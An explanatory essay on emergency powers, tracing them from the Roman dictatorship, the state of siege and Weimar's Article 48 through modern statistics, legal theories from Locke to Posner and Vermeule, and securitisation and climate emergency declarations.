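# Emergency powers and the suspension of normal political authority under existential threat

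## What emergency powers are and where they came from

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only when a stated kind of danger exists, like war, insurrection, an epidemic or a flood. They let officials do things that ordinary law forbids, such as searching a house without a warrant, banning a meeting, censoring a newspaper or seizing property. Republican Rome had an office for this purpose, and most national constitutions now provide for emergency powers in some form. The usual justification is that constitutional government divides authority among several bodies and makes them deliberate, which is too slow for some dangers. The standing worry is that whoever decides that the danger exists often gains power by doing so.

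### Four terms

An emergency power is a single permission to do something in an emergency that the law would not normally allow. Under a French statute of April 1955, for example, a prefect (the central government's official in a region) may order house searches that would normally need a judge's approval, but only while a state of emergency is in force.

A state of emergency is the formally declared period in which such powers are available. Italy's government declared one on 31 January 2020, and was the first to do so over COVID-19, according to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*

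A state of exception is the suspension of all or part of a legal order in the name of preserving it, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben popularized the term. Nazi Germany is the standard example. The regime never formally repealed the republican constitution of 1919 but ignored most of it for twelve years.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war that ruined harvests everywhere and left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. Politicians use "existential threat" more loosely, usually for a danger to the survival of one state, such as a war that would destroy a single country but leave everyone else able to rebuild. Almost all of the law and history of emergency powers concerns dangers to states or smaller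 dangers.

### Urgent action, shifted authority, suspended constitutions

People use the phrase "emergency powers" for three different legal events. In the mildest, a statute lets an agency act urgently within its own field. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, after two crashes. Congress and the courts kept all their powers, and the airlines could challenge the order.

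A declaration of emergency goes further, because it moves authority between branches of government, generally from parliament and the courts to the executive. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared a state of emergency, which the constitution at the time provided for. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) recount in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on the subject, that this enabled him to detain thousands of people without trial and dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. The constitution remained in force throughout the emergency.

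When a ruler suspends the constitution, its framework for emergency powers is suspended too. On 5 April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, suspended the constitution with the army's support, shut down Congress and purged the judiciary. *Emergency and Escape*, by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, calls this an *autogolpe*, the Spanish term for a coup by a leader against his own state.

To tell whether normal political authority has been suspended, it is better to ask who can still overrule the person giving the orders than how harsh the orders are. As Bjørnskov and Voigt point out, India's government imposed a strict national lockdown in 2020 by executive decree, without declaring a state of emergency or involving parliament. People often blur this distinction when they argue about new powers. Critics describe an agency's power to issue urgent orders as if it suspended the constitution,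 or defenders of rule by decree describe it as if it were an agency order such as a product recall.

### The Roman dictatorship

Writers on emergencies still return to the Roman dictatorship, mainly for its procedure. The Senate could order the consuls, the two heads of government elected each year, to appoint a dictator for six months (Antal, 2025, *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures on Democracy and Legal Systems*). One of the consuls then named the man, by custom someone other than himself. Each dictator was appointed for a specific task, usually to command an army against a particular enemy, but also to hold elections when the consuls could not, to put down sedition, or occasionally to drive a ceremonial nail into a temple wall. During the task he outranked every other magistrate and could suspend rights and legal procedures and deploy troops. When he had finished, he had to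 resign, and his decrees lapsed with his office.

The Roman Senate judged the danger, but a consul chose the dictator, and that consul did not get the power himself. The dictator could not make permanent law. His power seems to have been limited even during his term, since the Senate kept some oversight, the tribunes (officials who protected the common people) kept their veto, and some dictators faced prosecution afterwards.

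Romans often appointed dictators until the Second Punic War ended in 201 BC, and then appointed none for more than a century. From 121 BC the Senate had a cruder device that scholars call its final decree, a resolution urging the magistrates to protect the state. The decree gave political cover to magistrates who broke the law, but it did not suspend any law, and it had no fixed term.

Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the dictatorship in 82 BC but kept little more than its name. The popular assembly, meeting in a city his army controlled, passed a law that made him dictator, ratified his earlier illegal acts, and empowered him to legislate and remake the republic's institutions. The law set no end date, and Sulla eventually stepped down by his own choice. Julius Caesar later extended the term in stages. He held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, held it again in 48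 and 47, received it for ten years in 46, and became dictator in perpetuity early in 44. Assassins killed him within two months, and the consul Mark Antony had a law passed abolishing the dictatorship.

Sulla was appointed to change the political order, which earlier dictators had only had the authority to restore. Schmitt later called the earlier kind of dictatorship "commissarial" and Sulla's kind "sovereign", as Antal explains. The six-month rule depended on other people in Rome being strong enough to insist on it. It held for three centuries and failed once the candidate for dictator had an army that neither the Senate nor the assembly could refuse.

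### Martial law and the state of siege

Absolute monarchs did not need emergency provisions because they already held every power these could grant. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) argue in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that the provisions therefore appeared together with limited government. They name France, in 1795, as the first modern nation state to write them into a constitution.

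The French form was the state of siege (*état de siège*). Under a 1791 law, it transferred the civil authorities' powers over public order to the military commander when an enemy surrounded a fortified town. Later governments declared a state of siege in cities that no foreign army had come near, to deal with riots and revolutions. The model spread with French influence, through the Spanish constitutions of 1808 and 1812 to the new republics of Latin America. By 1850 twenty countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions, and Bjørnskov and Voigt class the legal systems of all twenty as French in origin.

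Britain and the countries that inherited its common law relied on martial law, under which soldiers govern for a time because the civil authorities cannot. Typically no statute specified in advance who could start it or what it permitted. Under a state of siege, the legislature monitors the government and can do so while the emergency lasts, whereas under martial law the ordinary courts do this, generally afterward. In the United States, for example, a military commission in Indiana sentenced a civilian, Lambdin Milligan, to death in 1864. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* in 1866, after the Civil War had ended, that the commission had no authority to try him while the ordinary courts were open.

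### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's republican constitution of August 1919, known as the Weimar constitution, placed the emergency power in the hands of an elected president. Article 48 had five paragraphs:

1. The president could use armed force to compel a German state to carry out its duties under national law.
2. If something seriously disturbed or endangered public safety and order, he could take the measures necessary to restore them, with troops if need be. To that end he could temporarily suspend seven listed rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property.
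3. He had to inform the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, without delay, and to revoke any measure if it so demanded.
4. In urgent cases a state government could take provisional measures of the same kind on its own territory.
5. A statute was to settle the details. The Reichstag never passed one.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, used the article 136 times by the usual count. He used it against uprisings from the left and the right and, during the hyperinflation of 1923, to make economic policy. By then lawyers and politicians accepted that "measures" could include decrees with the force of law, which the text did not mention. German jurists coined the phrase "constitutional dictatorship" for this presidential power, according to Antal, who cites Agamben. The Reichstag nevertheless remained the main lawmaker during Ebert's presidency, and the republic continued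 after his death.

In March 1930 Germany's coalition government broke up over how to fund unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party to lead a cabinet without a majority. That July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget, and Hindenburg put it into force by decree under Article 48. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as the article's third paragraph allowed. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag, using his power under another article, and issued a revised version of the decree. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the September election.

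Decrees now replaced statutes. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to about sixty. Brüning lasted until May 1932 because the Social Democrats, who feared something worse, declined to vote down his decrees. His successor, Franz von Papen, lacked even that support. In July 1932 Papen's government used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state.

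Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, under the ordinary rule for appointing chancellors. A decree of 4 February curbed the press. On the night of 27 February the Reichstag building burned, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. It suspended, until further notice, all seven rights that the article allowed a president to suspend, and it let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police began mass arrests, chiefly of Communists. The decree remained in force for as long as the regime lasted.

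The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 was not based on Article 48, though accounts of the period often conflate the two. It was a constitutional amendment, which needed two-thirds of the votes in the Reichstag, and it allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Use of Article 48 had, however, shaped the conditions for the vote. By then the police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. The Centre Party voted in favour, and only the Social Democrats voted against. The act had a four-year limit, which a one-party Reichstag later extended.

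### The text and the people

Bjørnskov and Voigt list six matters that any emergency constitution has to settle: what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors the measures, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. The drafting of Article 48 left both the definition of an emergency and the extent of the powers almost open. It let the president both declare an emergency and exercise the resulting powers, which the Roman procedure had kept separate, and it set no time limit. Its one serious check was the Reichstag's right to demand revocation, which was of little use because the president could dissolve the Reichstag. The lack of a ban on dissolution was normal for the period. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that no emergency constitution from before 1950 explicitly barred dissolving the legislature, but that by 2017, 15 per cent of emergency constitutions did.

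The politicians and parties were responsible for the rest. Ebert had governed under the same text of Article 48, and parliamentary government resumed after each of his emergencies. For more than a decade, the Reichstag failed to pass the statute that could have narrowed the article. Hindenburg and his advisers chose Brüning because they wanted a government free of the Social Democrats and of parliamentary majorities. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, so they could block any government, but they would never form one together. Hindenburg chose Hitler though the constitution did not require it, and the Centre Party gave Hitler its votes to amend the constitution.

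Better constitutional drafting would probably have mattered most in July 1930, when the Reichstag was still willing to use its veto and a ban on dissolving it would have kept the veto in force. By March 1933, deputies were in prison and a two-thirds majority was ready to give away the legislature's powers, so it is hard to see what wording would have helped.

### How common the provisions are today

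The press has reported that about 90 per cent of constitutions contain emergency provisions and that 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Both figures come from Bjørnskov and Voigt, who relied partly on other people's data.

The 90 per cent figure comes from the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt used it to count 171 countries with emergency provisions by 2013. In 1850, less than 60 per cent of sovereign states had them. The database leaves out statutes and unwritten conventions, so a country outside the 90 per cent may still have far-reaching emergency laws. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped their emergency provisions, and all but Austria later restored them.

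Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that gave the head of state the power to declare an emergency rose from 59 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2017. Some of these heads of state are ceremonial and sign what ministers give them, so the rise overstates the growth of one-person rule. About 70 per cent of these constitutions allowed rights to be suspended in both years. Bjørnskov and Voigt also score each constitution from 0 to 1 by how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31.

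*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) gives the other figure, 137 countries, based on an updated version of the dataset that Hafner-Burton and colleagues built. That dataset's coders searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1976 to 2007 using a list of key words, and checked at least three other sources when a report disclosed no emergency. They counted any official announcement of a "state of emergency", "state of siege" or the like as a declaration. The figure covers countries that made at least one declaration at national level in thirty years. It does not measure how often they did so or for how long. It is best read as a minimum, because Bjørnskov and Voigt elsewhere give the same number for the longer period from 1985 to 2019.

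Some of the 137 countries that declared emergencies are outside the 90 per cent whose constitutions provide for them. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries without such provisions, usually acting under a statute, declare emergencies more often than countries with them.

Other counts give a better idea of how common emergencies are. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found emergency conditions, declared or undeclared, in 1,193 of 3,555 country-years, about a third, among states that belonged to at least one of three major human rights treaties between 1977 and 2007.

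The COVID-19 pandemic then produced more simultaneous declarations than ever before. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, almost exactly half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency, and Bjørnskov and Voigt put the number for the whole pandemic at 125 or more. These totals exclude governments that ruled by decree without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president, Alberto Fernández, issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic but never declared a state of emergency. Earlier abuses had made such declarations deeply unpopular there.

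## Whether law can govern an emergency

People who write emergency provisions assume that a rule drafted in calm times can control how a government responds to a danger nobody has yet seen. Philosophers and lawyers have disputed that assumption since the seventeenth century, and the dispute is easiest to follow through one hypothetical case.

At noon, engineers tell a prime minister that the dam above a city of two million people will fail within the hour. She can save the city by having the army blow up an embankment on the far side of the reservoir, but the water would then destroy a town of 3,000 in a side valley. Soldiers would have to drag some residents from their homes, and might not reach everyone. No statute authorises any of this. Parliament is not sitting, and no court could hear the case in time.

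### Locke: acting against the law for the public good

The English philosopher John Locke discussed a small version of this case in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A house is on fire, and the way to stop it spreading is to pull down the house next door, whose owner has done nothing wrong. Obeying the law strictly would let the fire spread.

Locke argues that the purpose of government is to preserve everyone as far as possible. Legislatures are not always in session, and they are too large and slow for urgent business. Legislators cannot foresee every accident, and a generally good law can do harm if officials apply it rigidly. He concludes that the executive must have discretion to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the letter of the law. He calls this discretion prerogative.

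The prime minister may therefore blow up the embankment. She answers to the people, who judge whether her use of the power tends to help or harm them. Locke expects them to be lenient with a ruler who plainly means well, but he sees a danger in this leniency because a worse successor will cite the good ruler's acts as precedents. Locke's remedy is that the people should pass laws defining the prerogative more narrowly. He denies that this takes anything from the ruler, since no ruler ever had a right to harm the people.

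Locke had less to offer when ruler and people disagree about a particular act. The king of England decided when Parliament met, so Locke wrote that there could be "no judge on earth" between them. The people could only "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant armed resistance. That is far too drastic a remedy for one needlessly flooded town, and Locke himself expected revolt only when a majority felt the harm. A modern Lockean can reply that regular elections, and parliaments that meet without the ruler's permission, now provide that judge. But most of the voters who judge the prime minister will be among the two million people she saved, and hardly any will come from the valley.

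In a survey of scholars by Brodocz, Schölzel and Suntrup (2023), *Sind wir auf dem Weg in ein Zeitalter der Ausnahmezustände?* ("Are we heading into an age of states of exception?"), William Scheuerman, a political theorist at Indiana University, similarly argues that declared emergencies often just move a danger from one group to another. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American state governors often declared martial law during strikes in the name of law and order. This protected employers' property and exposed militant workers to serious danger.

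### Schmitt: whoever decides on the exception

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) joined the Nazi party in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records that he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his position of power in 1936 after infighting with academic rivals, and he never repented. Scholars disagree about whether he acted from ambition or conviction. He wrote his main works on emergencies in the 1920s, before he supported the Nazis, and opponents of his politics still debate them.

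Schmitt's book *Dictatorship* (1921) introduced the contrast between commissarial dictators, who restore an existing order, and sovereign dictators, who create a new one. In a short article with the same title, Schmitt (1926) counted the assembly that wrote the Weimar constitution in 1919 as a sovereign dictator, because no law limited it until the new constitution took effect. He wrote that only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable while a constitution is in force, even if the dictator's powers are extremely broad.

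In *Political Theology* (1922), which George Schwab translated into English, Schmitt went further and defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. By "exception" he meant the suspension of the entire legal order, not a police order or an ordinary emergency decree. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency, or list in advance what ending it will take.
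2. A constitution can therefore say at most who may act. It cannot limit what that person may do.
3. Legal rules work only where life is more or less normal, since no rule applies to chaos.
4. Somebody has to decide whether conditions are normal, and no existing rule can fully settle that decision.
5. Whoever makes the decision is the sovereign, and the legal order rests on that decision.

Schmitt might not count the order to flood the valley as an exception, because the rest of the law stays in force. His theory applies fully once the prime minister claims the power to suspend any law that gets in her way. She may then do whatever she thinks necessary and answers to no legal superior. If the head of the army countermanded her order and the soldiers obeyed him, he would be the sovereign.

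The argument is weakest between the first two steps. Without foreseeing a danger, legislators can still require that someone other than the ruler declare the emergency, that the powers lapse after six months, or that a court examine the measures afterwards. The Roman dictatorship had limits of this kind. Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, who have written a history of American emergency government, make a similar point in the survey by Brodocz and colleagues. They say that American legislators in the mid-twentieth century knew they could not anticipate everything a president might have to do, so they granted emergency powers by statute so that no president would have to suspend the constitution.

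Schmitt wrote that time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted measures make the question of sovereignty less pressing but do not remove it. He is right that someone with enough force can ignore these restrictions, but the same is true of every law, including the law against murder, and few people conclude from this that law cannot govern killing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty for Schmitt's theory. In many Western democracies, it seems that nobody could successfully suspend the whole legal order, yet these countries have one. The encyclopedia therefore interprets Schmitt as claiming that a legal system loses its legitimacy once no sovereign guarantees normal conditions. This interpretation avoids the counterexample but makes the theory much harder to test.

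Schmitt's defenders point out that in 1932 he wanted President Hindenburg to use his powers to save the state. Schwab recounts in his introduction that Schmitt feared a radical party could win power legally and then bar everyone else from competing for it. His critics reply that his defence of the constitution was hard to distinguish from a call for authoritarian government. Whichever side is right about 1932, his theory is flawed because it offers no way to distinguish a decision to rescue a constitution from a decision to destroy it. Schmitt denies that law can supply such a test.

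### Agamben: the exception as routine

Schmitt justified suspending the law as a way to make it applicable again. Agamben, in *State of Exception* (2003), argues that this justification no longer holds because the suspension does not end. During the world wars, he writes, every warring state resorted to the state of exception. Parliaments now routinely ratify decrees that governments have already issued, which gives the force of law to orders that are not laws. He concludes that the state of exception is becoming the dominant way of governing, including in democracies, often without a formal declaration.

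Agamben's main contemporary example is President George W. Bush's order of 13 November 2001. The Patriot Act, passed some weeks earlier, let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but required him to charge or expel them within seven days. Bush's order allowed indefinite detention and military trials for non-citizens suspected of terrorism. The men held at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime, and Agamben describes their detention as outside all legal control.

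Agamben does not give the prime minister a rule to follow, but he discusses a Roman parallel, the *iustitium*, a standstill of the law that the authorities proclaimed in grave danger. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed a citizen during a *iustitium* could later be tried for homicide. Agamben thinks such a magistrate was neither carrying out the law, nor breaking it, nor making new law. This would be little help to the people of the valley, who want to know whether they can take the prime minister to court.

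In the survey by Brodocz and colleagues, the sociologist Sven Opitz objects that analyses in this tradition tend to assume a space without law and so miss how much law governments use to restrict rights. During the first wave of COVID-19, the German state of Hesse published on average more than two new pandemic laws or ordinances a week. Agamben saw quarantine and distancing as further proof of his thesis, a conclusion Opitz attributes to Agamben's concepts.

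A follower of Agamben could answer that a stream of ordinances is a form of government by exception. But the concept then covers both the Nazi regime and a public health order, even though parliament authorised the order and courts can strike it down, which is the most important difference between them. The answer is more persuasive for Guantánamo. The US Supreme Court rejected Bush's military commissions in 2006 and confirmed the detainees' right to challenge their detention in court in 2008, so they were not permanently outside the law. Some of them still spent two decades there without a trial.

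### Rossiter: designing a dictatorship in advance

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought that democracies should plan for temporary dictatorship. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he studied ancient Rome and the crisis governments of Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He argued that constitutional government is designed for peaceful conditions and often cannot handle a great crisis. He concluded that a democracy in such a crisis must alter its government as far as the danger requires, and only to preserve the state, its constitution and its people's liberties.

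Rossiter gave eleven criteria for keeping the dictatorship constitutional. Three concern its beginning. It must be necessary to preserve the state and the constitutional order, the people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide to create it, and the plan for creating it must include a way to end it. While it lasts, the government must act on a legal basis, change rights and procedures no more than the crisis demands, and make nothing permanent. It must include representatives of every group that supports the constitution, and someone must remain answerable for every act. At the end, the people holding the power must not be the ones who decide when it stops, the dictatorship must not outlast the crisis, and the country must return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

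By these criteria, the prime minister may act if the constitution lets someone else, such as a judge on call, activate her powers within minutes. If it does not, she has to appoint herself. Rossiter admitted that Abraham Lincoln had done this in 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, but excused him on the ground that he had no alternative. The excuse is awkward because a rule against self-appointment matters most in the gravest emergencies. Rossiter's best defence is that such a breach shows constitution-makers what to repair. But Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken warn in the magazine *Risk&Regulation* (2019) that formally granting emergency powers can take considerable time and cause political conflict, even when people agree that someone needs the powers.

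Agamben's objection is more basic. Antal explains that, in Agamben's reading, the theorists of constitutional dictatorship were influenced by Schmitt and described how emergency government became an ordinary way of governing. Rossiter's last three criteria are meant to prevent this, but he could not make governments follow them.

### Constitutional and legislative models

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), compare two legal sources of emergency powers. Under the constitutional model, the constitution provides a special regime that temporarily replaces parts of the ordinary one, as in Rome. Under the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that delegates special, temporary powers to the executive, and parliament can supervise their use and repeal the statute. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had largely stopped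 using their constitutional provisions and relied on statutes instead.

Antal calls the aim of both models conservative because they seek to restore the previous order. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions*, a study of Pakistan and India, favours the legislative model because it is more compatible with limits on emergency power. That model was also the more common choice early in the pandemic. *Governance by extraordinary measures and the age of crises* (Antal, 2024) reports that 52 per cent of the 106 countries in one study relied on legislation.

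The drawback is that an emergency statute looks like any other, so there is no obvious sign of when it should be repealed. Ferejohn and Pasquino recognised the risk that special powers would become part of ordinary law. Supporters of the legislative model can reply that a simple majority can repeal a statute, whereas the constitutional model often leaves the decision to end emergency powers to the people who hold them.

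The legislative model does not help the prime minister if parliament has passed no relevant statute. But a legislature can write a statute that covers dangers it has not imagined, if it defines an emergency by the harm threatened. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare. It lets ministers make emergency regulations without a prior vote. These regulations can set aside other statutes or permit the destruction of property, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. A similar act could give the prime minister a legal basis for most of what she wants to do. So when no statute covers a catastrophe, it is often because legislators did not prepare, though they may instead have considered such a power and refused it.

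### Gross: breaking the law and admitting it

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that it is better to leave the law as it stands, let officials break it when they believe a calamity requires this, and make them disclose what they did. He expects governments in extreme danger to do whatever they think necessary. If courts stretch the law to approve what officials did, the approval becomes a precedent for lesser dangers. Justice Robert Jackson warned of this in 1944, when the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. But if everyone insists that officials obey the ordinary law whatever happens, Gross argues, officials will break it in secret and people will lose respect for it.

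The public then decides whether to forgive the official. Parliament can pass an act of indemnity, which shields her from legal liability. Prosecutors can decline to charge her, a jury can acquit her, or voters can re-elect her. They can also refuse, and Gross expects this uncertainty to make officials hesitate. The prime minister would give the order, announce that it was illegal, and face prosecution and lawsuits unless the public forgave her in one of these ways. Gross's proposal is close to Locke's prerogative. The main difference is that Gross requires a public confession and relies on ordinary institutions for the verdict.

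Germany came close to a real case of the open illegality Gross describes. Parliament passed an aviation security law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner, and the Constitutional Court struck that power down in 2006. The next year the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect people. His announcement was open, as Gross requires. But announcing an illegal act in advance turns it into a policy, and the court had already refused him the power he claimed.

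Critics doubt that the threat of punishment is real, because a frightened majority will usually forgive a leader who says she saved it, and leaders know this. Gross can reply that frightened judges also defer to leaders, and that his arrangement at least does less lasting damage, because forgiving one person for one act does not authorise the next. That is true of a pardon or an acquittal, but less clearly true of an act of indemnity, which is itself a law and can serve as a precedent for the next prime minister.

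### Dyzenhaus: legality throughout

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that governments can respond to an emergency without suspending legality. In his view, legality involves more than following the text of a statute. Officials must have public legal authority, give reasons, treat people fairly and accept review. He argues that unusual institutions can apply these principles when ordinary ones are unsuitable. For instance, a special tribunal can examine secret evidence with the help of security-cleared lawyers.

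Dyzenhaus warns against legal black holes, where the law does not control officials at all, as at Guantánamo in 2002. He also warns against grey holes, where some legal procedures exist but are so weak that the government can do as it pleases. He thinks grey holes are worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

*Liversidge v Anderson*, an English case of 1941, shows how courts can weaken a legal limit on emergency power. A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to have hostile associations. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he needed only to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that the cause had to be reasonable in fact. British judges later accepted Atkin's view, but too late to help the detainee, Robert Liversidge.

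On this approach the prime minister would have to justify her order afterwards in court. She could plead necessity, which many legal systems accept as a defence for breaking a law to prevent a greater harm. The judges would ask whether she had good reason to believe the engineers, whether a less destructive measure would have worked, and what the state owes the residents. British courts heard a similar case after British forces blew up oil installations in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the destruction was lawful but that the Crown owed the owners compensation. Parliament then passed an act that cancelled the compensation retroactively.

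The case partly supports Dyzenhaus, since judges applied general principles to an act that no statute had foreseen, but it also shows that a legislature can undo the result. A harder objection is that "necessity" is vague enough to become a grey hole itself. Dyzenhaus would answer that a vague standard still constrains officials if judges demand evidence and reasons, as Atkin did in wartime. His position therefore depends heavily on having judges like Atkin, who was the only dissenter in his case.

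### Posner and Vermeule: politics in place of law

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think Dyzenhaus asks for something courts cannot deliver. Vermeule argued in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that black and grey holes are unavoidable in American law. The statute that governs federal agencies exempts some military functions and contains loose terms such as "good cause", which judges read broadly when they are afraid of making a mistake about security.

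Posner and Vermeule make the wider argument in two books, *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that security and liberty sometimes conflict, so more of one can mean less of the other. The executive has better information than judges and legislators, and can act faster and in secret. Judges and legislators usually get involved only after the important decisions have been made, and their intervention is likely to make things worse. Posner and Vermeule conclude that both should defer heavily to the executive in an emergency. They also hold that the executive would still be accountable, because elections, public opinion and the need to be believed constrain a modern president more than law does.

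In Posner and Vermeule's view, the prime minister gives the order, courts accept her judgement unless it is plainly absurd, and she answers to the voters. But the valley's residents are again a small minority of those voters, who also depend on the government for much of what they know about the dam. Posner and Vermeule reply that leaders need the public's trust and will accept limits to get it, for example by appointing political opponents or an independent commission. This is plausible for a leader who expects to need that trust again, but much less so for one who means to stay in power without it.

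The law professor Richard Pildes objected in *Law and the President* (2012) that Posner and Vermeule separate law from politics too sharply. A clear legal rule helps opponents, journalists and civil servants agree that a leader has gone too far, so the political damage a leader suffers for an abuse comes partly from the law. Posner and Vermeule would answer that clear rules are rare in emergencies. Some are clear enough, though, such as a date on which a power expires.

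Their claim that legislatures and courts cannot do much is partly empirical. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested it in *The Bound Executive* (2021) by looking at governments' responses to the pandemic. Antal reports that they found legislatures took a direct part in the response in 64 per cent of the countries, and courts in 41 per cent. But a pandemic lasts for months, which gives other institutions time they would not have at the dam.

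### If the dam would have held

Suppose an inquiry later finds that the engineers misread a gauge and the city was never in danger, though twelve people died in the valley. Under Schmitt's theory, the prime minister made no legal mistake, since her decision settled what counted as an emergency. Voters and juries, on whom Locke, Gross, and Posner and Vermeule rely in different ways, will know how things turned out and may punish her for a reasonable error. They may also thank a leader whose reckless guess happened to be right. Dyzenhaus's court would do better because it would ask what she had reason to believe at noon.

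None of these judgements after the event would save the twelve. Only Rossiter's proposal might have saved them, because it requires someone else to agree before the powers take effect. A judge on call could telephone the dam and ask for a second reading of the gauge, which would take a few minutes of the hour.

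## How a threat becomes a declared emergency

Someone has to persuade a judge on call, a cabinet or a parliament that a danger is grave enough before they can declare an emergency. This political test usually comes before the legal one, and a threat can pass either without passing the other. Many parliaments have agreed that climate change is an emergency without giving anyone new powers. In 2022 most Canadian MPs agreed with their government that the country faced an emergency, but two courts have since ruled that the legal conditions for declaring one had not been met.

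### Securitisation

The best-known account of the political step comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars who worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen in the 1990s. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call it securitisation, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. They examine four things:

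- **Who speaks.** Usually this is a political leader, though generals, scientists and campaigners do it too.
- **What they say is threatened.** It may be a state, but also a currency, a culture or a species.
- **Which audience must accept the claim.** A minister may need to convince a cabinet, a parliament or the public.
- **What measures follow.** These break rules that would otherwise apply, for example on secrecy, spending or detention.

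Buzan and his colleagues call an attempt to persuade an audience that a threat exists a "securitising move", and count it as securitisation only if the audience accepts it. The American case for invading Iraq had different results with two audiences. President George W. Bush's administration said that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction threatened the United States. Congress accepted this and authorised war in October 2002. The UN Security Council heard the same claim but never authorised the invasion, which went ahead anyway.

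They deliberately leave aside whether the threat is real. The invading forces found no such weapons in Iraq, but that does not change the account of how Congress came to authorise the war. The theory can therefore explain why governments treat some dangers as matters of survival and leave deadlier ones to an ordinary ministry, but it is much less useful to an official deciding whether to raise the alarm. Rita Floyd tried to supply the missing standard in *The Morality of Security* (2019), arguing that securitisation is justified only if, among other conditions, the threat objectively exists.

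Thierry Balzacq, another critic, pointed out in 2005 that a leader often needs both moral support, which the public can give, and formal support, which only a body such as a parliament can give and which grants the actual powers. Treating climate change as an emergency has had a good deal of moral support.

### Climate emergency declarations

Darebin, a local council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in December 2016, and campaigners usually count it as the first government to do so. More than 2,000 national and local bodies followed over the next few years. The British House of Commons approved a climate emergency motion on 1 May 2019 without a vote. Canada's House of Commons passed one on 17 June 2019 by 186 votes to 63, and the next day the Canadian cabinet approved an oil pipeline expansion.

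Neither motion suspended a law or gave a minister a new power. Most supporters had instead asked for stricter targets and more money, which a parliament can provide by ordinary means. Britain adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050 that June, but the emergency vote may have made little difference, because the government had asked its climate advisers to study the question months before the vote.

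Buzan and his colleagues require only that the audience accept the threat fully enough to make emergency measures possible, whether or not anyone adopts them. The climate declarations probably fall short of that, because an MP who votes for the word "emergency" without having to give anything up has not agreed to measures such as petrol rationing.

In the United States, formally declaring a national emergency over the climate would have given the president additional powers. A 2015 law, for instance, lets the president restrict crude oil exports after declaring a national emergency. Campaigners pressed President Joe Biden to make a climate declaration, but he never did. In January 2025, President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over energy supply and told agencies to use emergency procedures to speed up energy projects, including oil and gas.

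Some writers think the climate threat should lead to real emergency powers. In *The State of Climate Exception*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Larry Alan Busk argues that cutting emissions fast enough would mean changing almost every part of economic life, and that people in rich countries will not vote for this. He also argues that courts would take too long to decide whether a government may seize land for wind farms or nationalise oil companies without compensation. Busk expects worsening disasters to push governments into emergency rule anyway. He concludes that people should argue about what a climate state of exception is for, since they cannot prevent one.

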